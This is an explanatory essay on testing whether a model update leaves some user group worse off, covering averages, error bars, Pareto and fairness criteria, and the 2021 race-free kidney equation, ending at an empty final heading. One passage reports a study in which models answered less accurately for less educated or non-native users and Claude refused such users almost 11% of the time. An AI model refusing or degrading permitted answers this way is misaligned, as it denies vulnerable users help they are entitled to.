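# Testing whether a model update leaves any group of users worse off

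## How a higher average can hide a loss for some users

A model update replaces a deployed AI model with another model for the same use. Companies that run chatbots, translation services or diagnostic tools update their models routinely, usually after the new model scores higher than the old one on a set of tests. A model with a higher overall score can still serve some of the people who depend on it worse, such as speakers of a less common language or patients over eighty. To test for such losses, evaluators give both models the same cases, sort the cases by group, and compare the two models within each group. If at least one group is better off and none is worse off, economists call the update a Pareto improvement.

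According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company changed GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on May 28, 2026 "to improve response style and quality" without renaming it. On the same day it retired two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, so anyone who still preferred them had to switch. In November it set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while GPT-6.2 was rolling out, and Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported complaints from users who thought the replacement was worse. Such complaints are evidence that some users feel worse served, but they are a poor guide to who those users are, how many there are, or whether the new model really gives them worse answers.

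### From single answers to an average

Testing an update requires a test set, a fixed collection of cases with a way to mark each answer. In the simplest kind, testers ask the model every question, score each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, and take the mean. This mean is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly.

Every question counts once, so a group with many questions moves the mean more than a group with few. Split up by group, the overall score is a weighted average:

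overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Here each s is one group's score, and each w is that group's share of all the questions. If both models answer the same questions, the shares stay fixed, and you can find the change in the overall score by multiplying each group's change by its share and adding the results.

For example, an assistant might answer health questions in four languages. Its developers run the old and new models on a test set of 10,000 questions, 7,000 of them in English and only 200 in Swahili. These figures are fictitious, but the proportions are fairly typical. The per-group change is the new model's score minus the old model's score for one group, in percentage points.

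| Language | Questions | Old model | New model | Per-group change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,000 | 80% | 84% | +4 | +2.80 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 74% | 77% | +3 | +0.60 |
| Hindi | 800 | 66% | 67% | +1 | +0.08 |
| Swahili | 200 | 60% | 56% | −4 | −0.08 |
| All | 10,000 | 77.28% | 80.68% | +3.40 | +3.40 |

Swahili speakers get 112 right answers after the update, down from 120, but the update still looks like a clear success if judged only by the average, which rises by 3.4 points. In the average, eight extra right answers in Hindi cancel out the eight lost in Swahili, even though they raise the Hindi score by only one point, which Hindi speakers would hardly notice.

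A much larger loss would barely change the average either. Suppose Swahili accuracy fell by 20 points instead of 4, from 60% to 40%. The group makes up 2% of the questions, so the additional 16-point loss would lower the new model's average by only 0.32 points, to 80.36%, which is still above the old model's 77.28%. Even if the new model got every Swahili question wrong, its average would be 79.56%, more than two points above the old model's.

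The average still hides the loss if each language gets equal weight. Swahili then counts for a quarter of the total, but the average of the four scores rises from 70% to 71%. Reweighting changes how much a loss lowers the average, but with any weights, a large enough gain elsewhere offsets it.

The weights also depend on who assembled the test, and may not match the people who use the system. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 judgments from LMArena, a public website where visitors see answers from two models side by side and vote for the better one. Programming and software development accounted for about 30% of the prompts. More than a thousand prompts were bare greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. The ranking of the models changed from one type of prompt to another, so a model's place on the overall list depends a good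 deal on what those voters typed. Similarly, if Swahili speakers made up 10% of the health assistant's users but accounted for only 2% of its test questions, the average would give their loss a fifth of the weight it should have.

### How much of a score is luck

The table's 56% and 60% record how the assistant did on 200 particular questions, but Swahili speakers care about how it will do on questions they have yet to ask. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. A decision about an update nearly always depends on generalized accuracy, which the tester can only estimate from benchmark accuracy.

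Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a very large, unseen population of questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The sampling error is the difference between the model's score on the test and the score it would get on the whole population. We can't know the sampling error in a given test, but the assumption lets us calculate its typical size.

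A second source of luck is that language models usually generate their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. According to the documentation for *evalci* (2026), a statistical software library, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

The standard error expresses the typical size of this combined luck. It is the spread (in technical terms, the standard deviation) that scores would have if testers could repeat the whole test many times with fresh questions. For independent questions marked right or wrong, the estimate is

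standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the score as a proportion and n the number of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works the formula through for HumanEval, a well-known test consisting of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Since n sits under a square root, testers need four times as many questions to halve the error. Small groups are therefore expensive to measure well: the old model's Swahili score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, against about half a point for English.

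Groups shrink quickly when testers combine properties. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in it, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic, so a score for that last group is nearly worthless by itself.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, so the model that solved half of HumanEval gets an interval from roughly 42% to 58%. The 95% describes the method used to compute the interval. If testers repeatedly computed such intervals from valid samples, about 95% of them would contain the true value, but no one can tell from the data whether this one does. As Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in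 *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, it is therefore wrong to say that the true score has a 95% chance of lying between those two numbers.

### What a significance test can and cannot rule out

Testers often want a yes-or-no answer when they compare two models, so they use a significance test. They start with a null hypothesis, typically that the two models would score equally on the whole population of questions. They then compute the P value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the calculation were true. If P is at or below a cut-off fixed beforehand, by convention 0.05, they call the difference statistically significant. When the 95% interval for the difference, taken from the same calculation, excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level.

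A very large test can make a trivial difference statistically significant. For model updates, the more dangerous mistake is taking "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". In a fictional comparison by Miller, a model called Galleon scores 3.1 points lower on HumanEval than one called Dreadnought, with a 95% interval for the difference from −7.2 to +1.0. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a deficit of seven points. If Galleon were the update, a manager could not conclude from "no significant difference" that users would lose nothing. The data are compatible with either a slight gain or a serious loss, and HumanEval's 164 questions are too few to tell which.

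A P value is calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot measure how likely that hypothesis is (Halsey, 2025, *Saying 'no' with confidence*). A nonsignificant result therefore does not show that there is no effect, but trained researchers often read it that way. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding made this mistake. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found similar misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

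Treating "no significant loss" as proof that a small group lost nothing favors the update. The fewer Swahili questions a developer tests, the wider the confidence interval and the more likely the result is "no significant loss", whatever has happened to Swahili speakers. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and a test with low power will usually find no significant loss even when the update has harmed the group. To support the claim that a group has lost nothing that matters, testers have to say in advance how large a loss would matter and then show that the data rule out a loss that large.

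### Comparing groups and comparing models

Scoring each group separately, now called disaggregated evaluation, is older in medicine than in AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration required clinical trial results to be reported separately by groups such as age, race and gender. In AI the best-known early example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each released model come with a document of a page or two giving its results by group and by combinations of groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations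 of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) set out the choices that shape such an evaluation, including who conducts it, which groups it covers, where the data come from and which measure of performance it uses. It also cautioned that comparing group scores without allowing for chance can mislead.

Most of this work compares groups under one model, for example by testing whether a classifier works less well for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Testing an update requires comparing the old and new models within each group, and the two kinds of comparison can give different results. In the health example, both groups gained from the update, but English speakers' lead over Hindi speakers grew from 14 points to 17. Someone tracking only the gap would conclude that the update made things worse.

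A gap between groups can also narrow only because the group that was ahead has fallen back, which is easier to mistake for progress. Ceross and Zhu (2026) point this out in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*. If English accuracy had dropped from 80% to 70% while accuracy in the other languages stayed the same, the gap between English and each of them would have shrunk, but no user would have been better served. For this reason, when Ceross and Zhu compare an updated model with its unchanged predecessor on the same cases, they report each group's change alongside the change in the gap.

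*Basics of Disaggregated Analysis*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's Responsible AI Tracker, warns that an update meant to raise overall accuracy can introduce failures for particular groups. The tool displays one group's results across successive models. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes an experiment on real data in which researchers retrained a model for predicting health insurance because its performance had decayed for one subgroup. When applied to everyone, the retrained model did better than the original on that subgroup but worse on another.

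## What it means for no group to be worse off

An update is a Pareto improvement if it helps at least one group and harms none. If Δ stands for the per-group change and there are k groups, the criterion is

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, …, Δₖ ≥ 0, and at least one Δ > 0

The health assistant's update fails the criterion because Swahili speakers lose four points. Suppose the developers repair the new model so that it answers 60% of the Swahili questions correctly, as the old one did, and change nothing else. The per-group changes are then +4, +3, +1 and 0, so the update meets the criterion. English speakers' lead over Swahili speakers still grows from 20 points to 24.

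Economists usually apply the idea of a Pareto improvement to individuals. It is a weaker requirement when applied to groups, because a group's average can stay the same while some members gain and others lose. If the repaired model misses 15 Swahili questions that the old model got right, and gets 15 others right that the old model missed, the group's average doesn't change, but a user who asks one of the first 15 is worse off.

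A model can also be Pareto optimal without being a Pareto improvement on the model it replaces. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) uses the standard definition: a model is Pareto optimal if any alternative that helps one group harms another. A model that scores 90% in English and 50% in Swahili would be Pareto optimal if nobody could build one that does better in either language without doing worse in the other. But if it replaced a model that scores 80% in English and 60% in Swahili, the Swahili score would fall by ten points.

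### Similar standards that allow losers

Several other standards sound similar to this one. The table starts from the old assistant's scores in three of its languages. For each standard, it gives a fictitious new model that meets that standard and lists the groups that lose in the last column.

| Standard | English | Hindi | Swahili | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Old model, for comparison* | 80% | 66% | 60% | |
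| Equal performance | 58% | 58% | 58% | All three |
| Narrower gap | 76% | 66% | 62% | English |
| Better worst group | 80% | 64% | 63% | Hindi |
| Gains that could cover the losses | 84% | 67% | 56% | Swahili |
| Better on every metric | 84% | 67% | 56% | Swahili |
| No group worse off | 84% | 67% | 60% | None |

An update that lowers a model's score to 58% in every language makes its performance perfectly equal but leaves every group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness measures encourage it because they are based only on differences in performance between groups. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) found it in real models, where methods that equalized performance between groups did so by lowering it for all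 of them.

Narrowing the gap between groups is a weaker aim than leaving no group worse off. In the table's example, Swahili speakers gain two points, but English speakers lose four. Someone who cares a great deal about equality might accept that exchange, even though it leaves English speakers worse off.

A developer who follows the worst-group standard looks only at the lowest score, which rises from 60% to 63%, and ignores the two points that Hindi speakers lose. The two standards can also conflict in the other direction. The repaired update raises the score for every language except Swahili, but it is no improvement by the worst-group standard because the lowest score stays at 60%.

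The fourth standard comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose each right answer is worth a dollar to the person who gets it. On the original 10,000 test questions, English, Spanish and Hindi speakers gain $348 in total and Swahili speakers lose $8. The winners could pay the $8 and keep $340, so the update passes. But the test doesn't require them to pay, and if they don't, Swahili speakers bear the loss. Tibor Scitovsky, another economist, found that the test can approve a change and then also approve reversing it.

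AI developers also call a model a Pareto improvement when it is better on several metrics at once. A new assistant that raises average accuracy and cuts the average response time from three seconds to two is better on both metrics, but Swahili speakers could still get fewer right answers. Han and colleagues point out that their mathematics works equally well with metrics in place of groups, but users can't learn from a claim about metrics how their own group fared.

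### Positive-sum fairness in medical imaging

*Positive-Sum Fairness* (Belhadj, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version of the no-losers criterion for programs that read medical images. It argues that equal performance can be the wrong aim in medicine, because the best achievable score differs between groups when a disease is more common or harder to detect in one of them. It therefore accepts a wider gap as harmless if overall performance rises and no group's performance falls.

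Belhadj and colleagues' method compares each candidate replacement with a baseline model by measuring the change in overall performance and the change for the group that gained least. If the change for that group is zero or more, no group is worse off. Developers can require that neither change be negative, which comes very close to the criterion above. But the method also lets developers trade the two off, so a large overall gain can offset a loss for some group.

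To test the idea, the researchers trained four versions of a neural network on 237,972 chest X-rays and tested them on 3,403 others, with patients divided into five groups by self-reported race. The baseline version received only the image, and the second also received the patient's race. They trained the third to predict race from the image as well as the medical findings, and the fourth to discard whatever in the image reveals race. They measured performance by AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the finding than to a random image without it.

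For lung lesions, the version that received the patient's race did better than the baseline in every group, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew. The version that discarded information about race narrowed the gap but did worse than the baseline in at least one group. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have chosen the second version, even though it left at least one group worse off.

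This clear contrast comes from one of the four findings Belhadj and colleagues studied. They also left out any group with fewer than five positive or five negative cases, so their test could not detect a loss in a group that small. They warn that a developer pursuing overall gains may concentrate on large groups, and that a model can pass their test without being fair in an egalitarian sense.

### Comparing each gain with what was possible

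The same gain can be a larger share of the possible improvement for one group than for another. In an illustration by Han and colleagues, a credit-scoring model could improve on a crude baseline by at most 100 points for borrowers with long credit histories and 20 points for borrowers with little credit history. A 10-point gain for both groups would be a tenth of the possible improvement for the first group and half for the second.

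Han and colleagues therefore measure a group's gain as a fraction of the largest gain it could have had:

relative improvement = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − error of the best model for that group)

A value of 1 means no available model would serve the group better, 0 means the group does as well as under the baseline, and a negative value means it does worse. For each available model, the developer computes this fraction for every group and notes the lowest, then chooses the model whose lowest fraction is highest. This rule, the maximin relative improvement criterion, matches a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for bargaining problems, with the groups as the bargainers and the baseline as what they get if they fail to agree.

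An older rule, minimax regret, uses absolute amounts. A group's regret is the model's error for that group minus the error of the group's own best model, and the developer picks the model whose largest regret is smallest. Han and colleagues give an example in which this rule harms a group.

In their example, an outcome y depends on a quantity x along a straight line, with a slope of 2 in one group and 7 in the other. A single model must use the same slope, θ, for both groups. Its average squared error is (θ − 2)² + 1 in the slope-2 group and (θ − 7)² + 9 in the slope-7 group, where the 1 and the 9 come from noise that no model can predict. The baseline ignores x, so its θ is 0.

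The regrets are (θ − 2)² and (θ − 7)². The larger regret is smallest at θ = 4.5, halfway between the two slopes, where the regrets are equal. The relative improvements are 1 − (θ − 2)²/4 in one group and 1 − (θ − 7)²/49 in the other, which are equal at θ = 28/9, or about 3.11.

| Rule | θ | Error, slope-2 group | Error, slope-7 group | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 5.00 | 58.00 | 0% and 0% |
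| Minimax regret | 4.5 | 7.25 | 15.25 | −56% and 87% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 3.11 | 2.23 | 24.12 | 69% and 69% |

Minimax regret leaves the slope-2 group, the harder one to predict, with an error of 7.25, which is worse than the 5.00 it would get from a model that ignored x. This happens because using x can reduce this group's error by at most 4, compared with 49 for the other group, so a regret of 6.25 exceeds the largest possible improvement.

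Han and colleagues prove that their own rule cannot leave any group worse off than under the baseline, provided that the baseline is one of the models the developer could choose. The rule chooses the model whose lowest relative improvement across the groups is highest. The baseline's relative improvement is zero in every group, so the chosen model's lowest must be at least zero.

The intended baseline is crude, such as predicting the average for everyone. But if a developer uses the old model as the baseline, the same reasoning applies to updates, and whichever candidate wins, no group does worse than before. The winner may be the old model itself if every available change would make some group worse off. The guarantee also applies to true errors, which a developer can only estimate. To compute the fractions, the developer needs to know how well the best model for each group would do, which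 may mean training a separate model for every group.

### Should developers release only updates without losers?

A developer could go further and make the criterion a condition of release. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. People rely on the present model.
2. If an update harms some of them, no one can assume that anybody will make up their loss.
3. The developer can usually find an alternative that harms no group.
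4. It is wrong to impose an uncompensated loss on people who rely on you when you could have avoided it.

If all four premises are true, a developer who finds that an update leaves some group worse off should usually hold it back and look for a version that doesn't. The fourth premise is moral, and most people would accept it in other settings, such as a pharmacy that changes its suppliers. The other three are partly factual, and each faces a serious objection.

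Users learn what a model is good at and come to rely on it for that. A nurse who has found the assistant reliable on drug doses in Swahili will keep trusting it after an update makes it less reliable, because nothing on her screen warns her. She may also be unable to keep the old model, as happened to users of o3 and GPT-4.5.

People can rely on an arrangement that was unjust from the start. Suppose an assistant is good in English because its developers spent nearly all of their budget on English data. An update then lowers its English score from 80% to 79% and raises its Swahili score from 60% to 75%. A strict rule against making any group worse off would block this update, and every later model would have to match an English score that was achieved by neglecting other languages.

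A defender can reply that the developers should look for a model that scores 80% and 75%, since better answers in Swahili do not require worse ones in English. This reply works for a question-answering system if the third premise holds. It fails when a model is used to allocate something scarce, such as loans or donor kidneys, because one group can then gain only if another loses. In such cases, people who lose an unfair advantage have no claim to keep it, though they may deserve a warning and time to adjust.

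The 280 extra right answers in English do not compensate a Swahili speaker who gets a wrong answer. The developers could pay for a telephone helpline in Swahili, but they are not obliged to, and the update passes the Kaldor–Hicks standard whether or not they do.

The objection to a no-losers rule is that it gives every group, however small, a veto. If the developers withhold the update, speakers of the other three languages go without 348 right answers so that Swahili speakers can keep eight. The exchange would look even stranger with a smaller group. Anyone who can persuade the developers to track a new group also gains the power to block a release.

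The defender can also point to the lopsided numbers, though. If the gains are so much larger than the loss, the developers can give up a little of them to repair the loss, or to keep the old model running for the group that needs it. They can also agree beforehand on which groups count and on a margin below which they will treat a loss as none. But the defender has no answer to the urgent case. If the old model sometimes recommends a lethal dose and the new one never does, the developers should release the new one today, even if that means eight wrong answers in Swahili.

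When a system can tell which group a user belongs to, developers can always avoid leaving any group worse off by sending each user to whichever model serves that group better. In the running example, Swahili questions would go to the old model and all others to the new one. The scores would be 84%, 77%, 67% and 60%, and the average would be 80.76%, slightly higher than with the new model alone.

Researchers have built more refined versions of this. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, an AAAI-26 paper, describes a system with specialized components for each demographic group and a selection step that must do no harm, and tests it on three medical datasets. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* pursues the same goal without information about group membership during training. Results on a few diagnostic datasets cannot establish that an alternative "usually"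 exists for a general chatbot, where groups overlap and the system often has no information about who is asking. Running two models also costs more than running one.

The premise becomes harder to defend when developers track several metrics. Suppose they track four groups on five metrics, and the update has a 95% chance of avoiding a loss on each of the 20 scores. If the scores moved independently, the chance of no loss anywhere would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With ten groups and ten metrics, it would be less than 1%. Real scores tend to move together, so these figures are too low. Even so, a developer who allowed no loss on any metric for any group would release very few updates. Choosing the better model for each group does not solve this, because the new model may be more accurate but slower for the same group.

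The best reply is to treat trade-offs within a group differently from trade-offs between groups. If Swahili speakers get slower but more accurate answers, the people who wait longer are also the ones who get better answers. That comes much closer to compensating them than a gain for English speakers does. Developers can therefore combine each group's metrics into one score, using weights chosen in advance, and apply the no-losers criterion to that score. This only reduces the problem, because the weights will suit some members of a group better than others.

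Given these objections, a no-losers rule needs exceptions, but it can still be the default. A developer who wants to release an update that harms a group should have to show that the update is urgent, that the group's old advantage was unfair, or that a serious search found no alternative.

### The race-free kidney equation

A 2021 change to a medical formula shows how hard such a case can be. Doctors diagnose kidney disease using the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly takes an elaborate test, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex, and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A formula from 2009 also used race. Earlier studies had found higher average creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR, so the formula multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159. If a white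 patient's estimate was 55, a Black patient of the same age, sex, and creatinine level would get 64. A GFR below 60 is one sign of chronic kidney disease, and only the white patient's estimate would be below 60.

In September 2021, a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a new equation that does not use race. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, the recommendation rested mainly on a study led by Lesley Inker. Her team compared several equations with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. In the table, "bias" is the typical error in milliliters per minute, adjusted for body size, and a plus sign means the equation overestimated kidney function. "Within 30%" is the share of patients whose estimate was within 30% of the measured value, and "right stage" is the share placed in the correct GFR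 category. Each cell gives the figure for Black patients first, then for all others.

| Equation | Bias | Within 30% | Right stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, creatinine, with race | +3.7 / +0.5 | 85.1% / 89.5% | 63.2% / 68.5% |
| 2009, race multiplier dropped | −7.1 / +0.5 | 86.4% / 89.5% | 59.2% / 68.5% |
| 2021, creatinine, without race | −3.6 / +3.9 | 87.2% / 86.5% | 61.8% / 66.7% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C, without race | −0.1 / +2.9 | 90.5% / 90.8% | 68.4% / 70.2% |

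The 2021 creatinine equation, which the task force recommended, leaves at least one group worse off on each of the three measures. The share of estimates within 30% of measured kidney function rose by 2.1 points for Black patients and fell by 3.0 for everyone else, so it fell by about 2.3 points across the whole sample. The share of patients placed in the right stage fell slightly in both groups. The bias changed direction for Black patients but stayed about the same size, while for everyone else it grew from 0.5 to 3.9.

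Other standards lead to different verdicts. The worst-served group's score on the 30% measure rose from 85.1% to 86.5%, and the gap between the groups nearly closed, but the gap in bias more than doubled, from 3.2 to 7.6. Simply dropping the race multiplier, as some hospitals had already done, would have passed the no-losers test on the 30% measure, since Black patients gained 1.3 points and nothing changed for anyone else. But it made Black patients' kidneys look much sicker than they were and put another four in a hundred of them in the wrong stage.

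The size of an error matters less to a patient than what doctors do because of it. The old formula tended to overestimate kidney function in Black patients, and the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* also found this tendency in race-specific creatinine equations. Overestimates can postpone diagnosis and treatment, and The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the race-based calculation delayed Black patients' access to kidney transplants for years. An underestimate can bring treatment sooner, but it can also lead to a false diagnosis or keep a patient from a drug that is unsafe for weak kidneys. Inker's team projected that under the new equation, about 620,000 more Black adults in the US would count as having chronic kidney disease, and about 3.15 million fewer adults of other races would. Some of those 3.15 million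 would really have the disease.

Over ten months, the task force considered 26 approaches and judged them on six attributes, only one of which was performance against measured GFR. Its final report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (2022), gives four reasons for the choice: the equation does not include race, its developers drew on a diverse set of participants, its potential harms do not disproportionately affect any one group, and every laboratory could adopt it immediately. In the organizations' announcement, *National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology Release New Way* (2021), one of the task force's leaders said that the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

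The reason about harm differs from the no-losers criterion because it requires losses to be spread evenly, so a change that leaves everyone somewhat worse off can meet it. Biases of −3.6 and +3.9 fit this standard well because they are nearly equal in size. The reason about race is close to the objection that the old equation may have been unjust. Race is a social category, and a single multiplier for all Black patients ignores the differences among them. Someone who thinks doctors should never have used the old equation will not see its accuracy for other patients as something to protect. Inker's team also judged the new equation accurate enough for many clinical purposes, so one could say the loss falls within an acceptable margin, although the task force did not present it as a margin fixed beforehand.

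Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, rejects this reasoning. He argues that the old formula led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR, so there was no injustice to correct. He also cites a higher projection, that 5.51 million adults who are not Black would lose their diagnosis. The evidence on his first point is mixed. The old formula was unbiased for both groups in the data its developers used to derive it, but in the newer sample it overestimated GFR by 3.2 units more in Black patients than in others.

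The table also includes an option that comes close to leaving neither group worse off. An equation that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C, beats the 2009 creatinine formula for both groups on the 30% measure and on the share in the right stage. Only the bias for patients who are not Black is worse, at 2.9 instead of 0.5. Few laboratories routinely measured cystatin C in 2021, so the task force recommended the new creatinine equation for immediate use and called for a national effort to make cystatin C testing more widely available. A later English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, supports wider testing. Among its participants, the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for white people, but the study found no evidence of such a difference for any equation that included cystatin C.

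KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more medical specialties have since moved away from race-based tools. But health systems have adopted the new kidney equation unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026), so a patient's estimated kidney function can still depend on which system calculates it.

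## How the groups are chosen

The study behind the 2021 kidney equation compared Black patients with everyone else. If the new equation had worked especially badly for Asian women over seventy, the comparison would not have shown it, because their results were averaged with those of more than three thousand other people. Any claim that no group is worse off therefore depends on the partition, the division of users into groups that do not overlap.

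A finer partition makes the test stricter. When both models have answered the same questions, merging small groups into a larger one averages their changes in score. As with the overall score, each small group's change is weighted by its share of the larger group's questions. So if none of the small groups got worse, the larger group can't have got worse either.

The reverse fails, because a positive average can contain negative terms. Take the repaired update to the health assistant, which raises the scores in English, Spanish and Hindi and leaves Swahili at 60%. No language group loses. But the developers could split the English speakers by whether English is their first language:

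| English speakers | Questions | Old model | New model | Per-group change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 6,000 | 81.5% | 86.5% | +5 |
| Second language | 1,000 | 71% | 69% | −2 |
| All | 7,000 | 80% | 84% | +4 |

The update passes when first- and second-language speakers are counted together as one of four groups, because the 300 extra right answers for first-language speakers outweigh the 20 fewer for second-language speakers. It fails when they are counted separately, which makes five groups.

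If all users form one group, an update passes as long as the average does not fall, but if each user is a separate group, almost every update fails. If the 10,000 test questions came from 10,000 different people, one question that only the old model got right would be enough to fail the update. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about single models: you can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassifies. In the same way, every update that gets anything newly wrong harms the group of people who asked those questions. Nobody could have identified that group before the test, so its loss does not help predict who will lose next. Testers need groups that they can define without looking at the results and that are large enough to measure.

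### Combinations of traits

Testers often check one trait at a time, for example by comparing men with women and then younger people with older ones. An update can pass both checks and still harm half of its users. In this fictitious case the four inner groups are equally large:

| Per-group change | Under 50 | 50 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| Men | −2 | +6 | +2 |
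| Both sexes | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Kearns and colleagues call such a pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women, so it accepts half of each sex and half of each race but no black women. They found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, reports that common methods for making models fair often satisfy a fairness requirement for each trait but violate it substantially for combinations of traits.

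Testers can also check combinations of traits, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If testers also want groups that leave some traits open, such as women of any age, the number rises to 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking a classifier against all such groups is computationally hard in the worst case, so no fast method is likely to find the worst-treated group every time. Ordinary learning algorithms can still search well in practice, and the researchers used them on a crime dataset with 18 protected traits.

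Computers can search thousands of groups, but most will be about as small as the group of six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes test set. If the health assistant's developers combine language with six age bands, two sexes and five levels of education, they will have fewer than four Swahili questions per group. Splitting by even one trait can produce groups this small if the data are uneven. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which tests how well AI tutors handle students with challenging behavior, draws 318 of its 518 cases from North America and two from Africa. Averaged over 11 models, the success rate for long-term advice was 33.8% overall and 81.8% for the African cases. Two cases are too few to conclude that the tutors are better at helping African students.

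### Where groups come from

Many testers begin with the traits that anti-discrimination law protects, such as race, sex, religion and disability. The EU's AI Act leaves the list more open. Under Article 27, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public bodies and some private companies must, before first using a high-risk AI system, name the groups it is likely to affect and the harms each could suffer. They must revise this assessment only if they consider that something in it has changed, so an update does not automatically lead to a new list.

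Legal lists also omit traits that matter for a particular product. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from LinkedIn, its authors' employer. A feature that spreads job news through members' contacts can widen the gap between well-connected people and everyone else, and no law protects people with few contacts.

Language is the easiest trait to use for grouping a chatbot's users, because it is evident from their questions. But language alone does not capture dialect or fluency. Someone who switches to English because the assistant's Swahili is poor will count as an English speaker, and more people will switch as the Swahili gets worse.

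Groups can also be based on traits that users report themselves. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, sorted them by age, ethnicity and politics, and had them chat with two unnamed models at once and choose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but Americans aged 18 to 34 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first. Going by these rankings, replacing Magistral with Gemini would have pleased users on average but disappointed young Americans. Such data leaves out people who don't join paid panels or won't answer questions about themselves.

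Inventing users is cheaper than studying real ones. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3. On the questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a person with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and least accurate when the person was both. Claude refused to answer poorly educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. These models are long out of date, but the design suits updates well because the old and new versions of a model can answer identical questions for every group.

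The weakness of using invented users is that they may be caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge about the biographies they used. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had one language model rephrase questions as a white man, a Black woman and so on might ask them, then compared another model's answers. For questions with no correct answer, they measured only how much the answers differed between groups, so a difference could mean that one group got worse answers or only different ones. It is also hard to be sure that real Black women would phrase the questions that way.

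### Guessing the group

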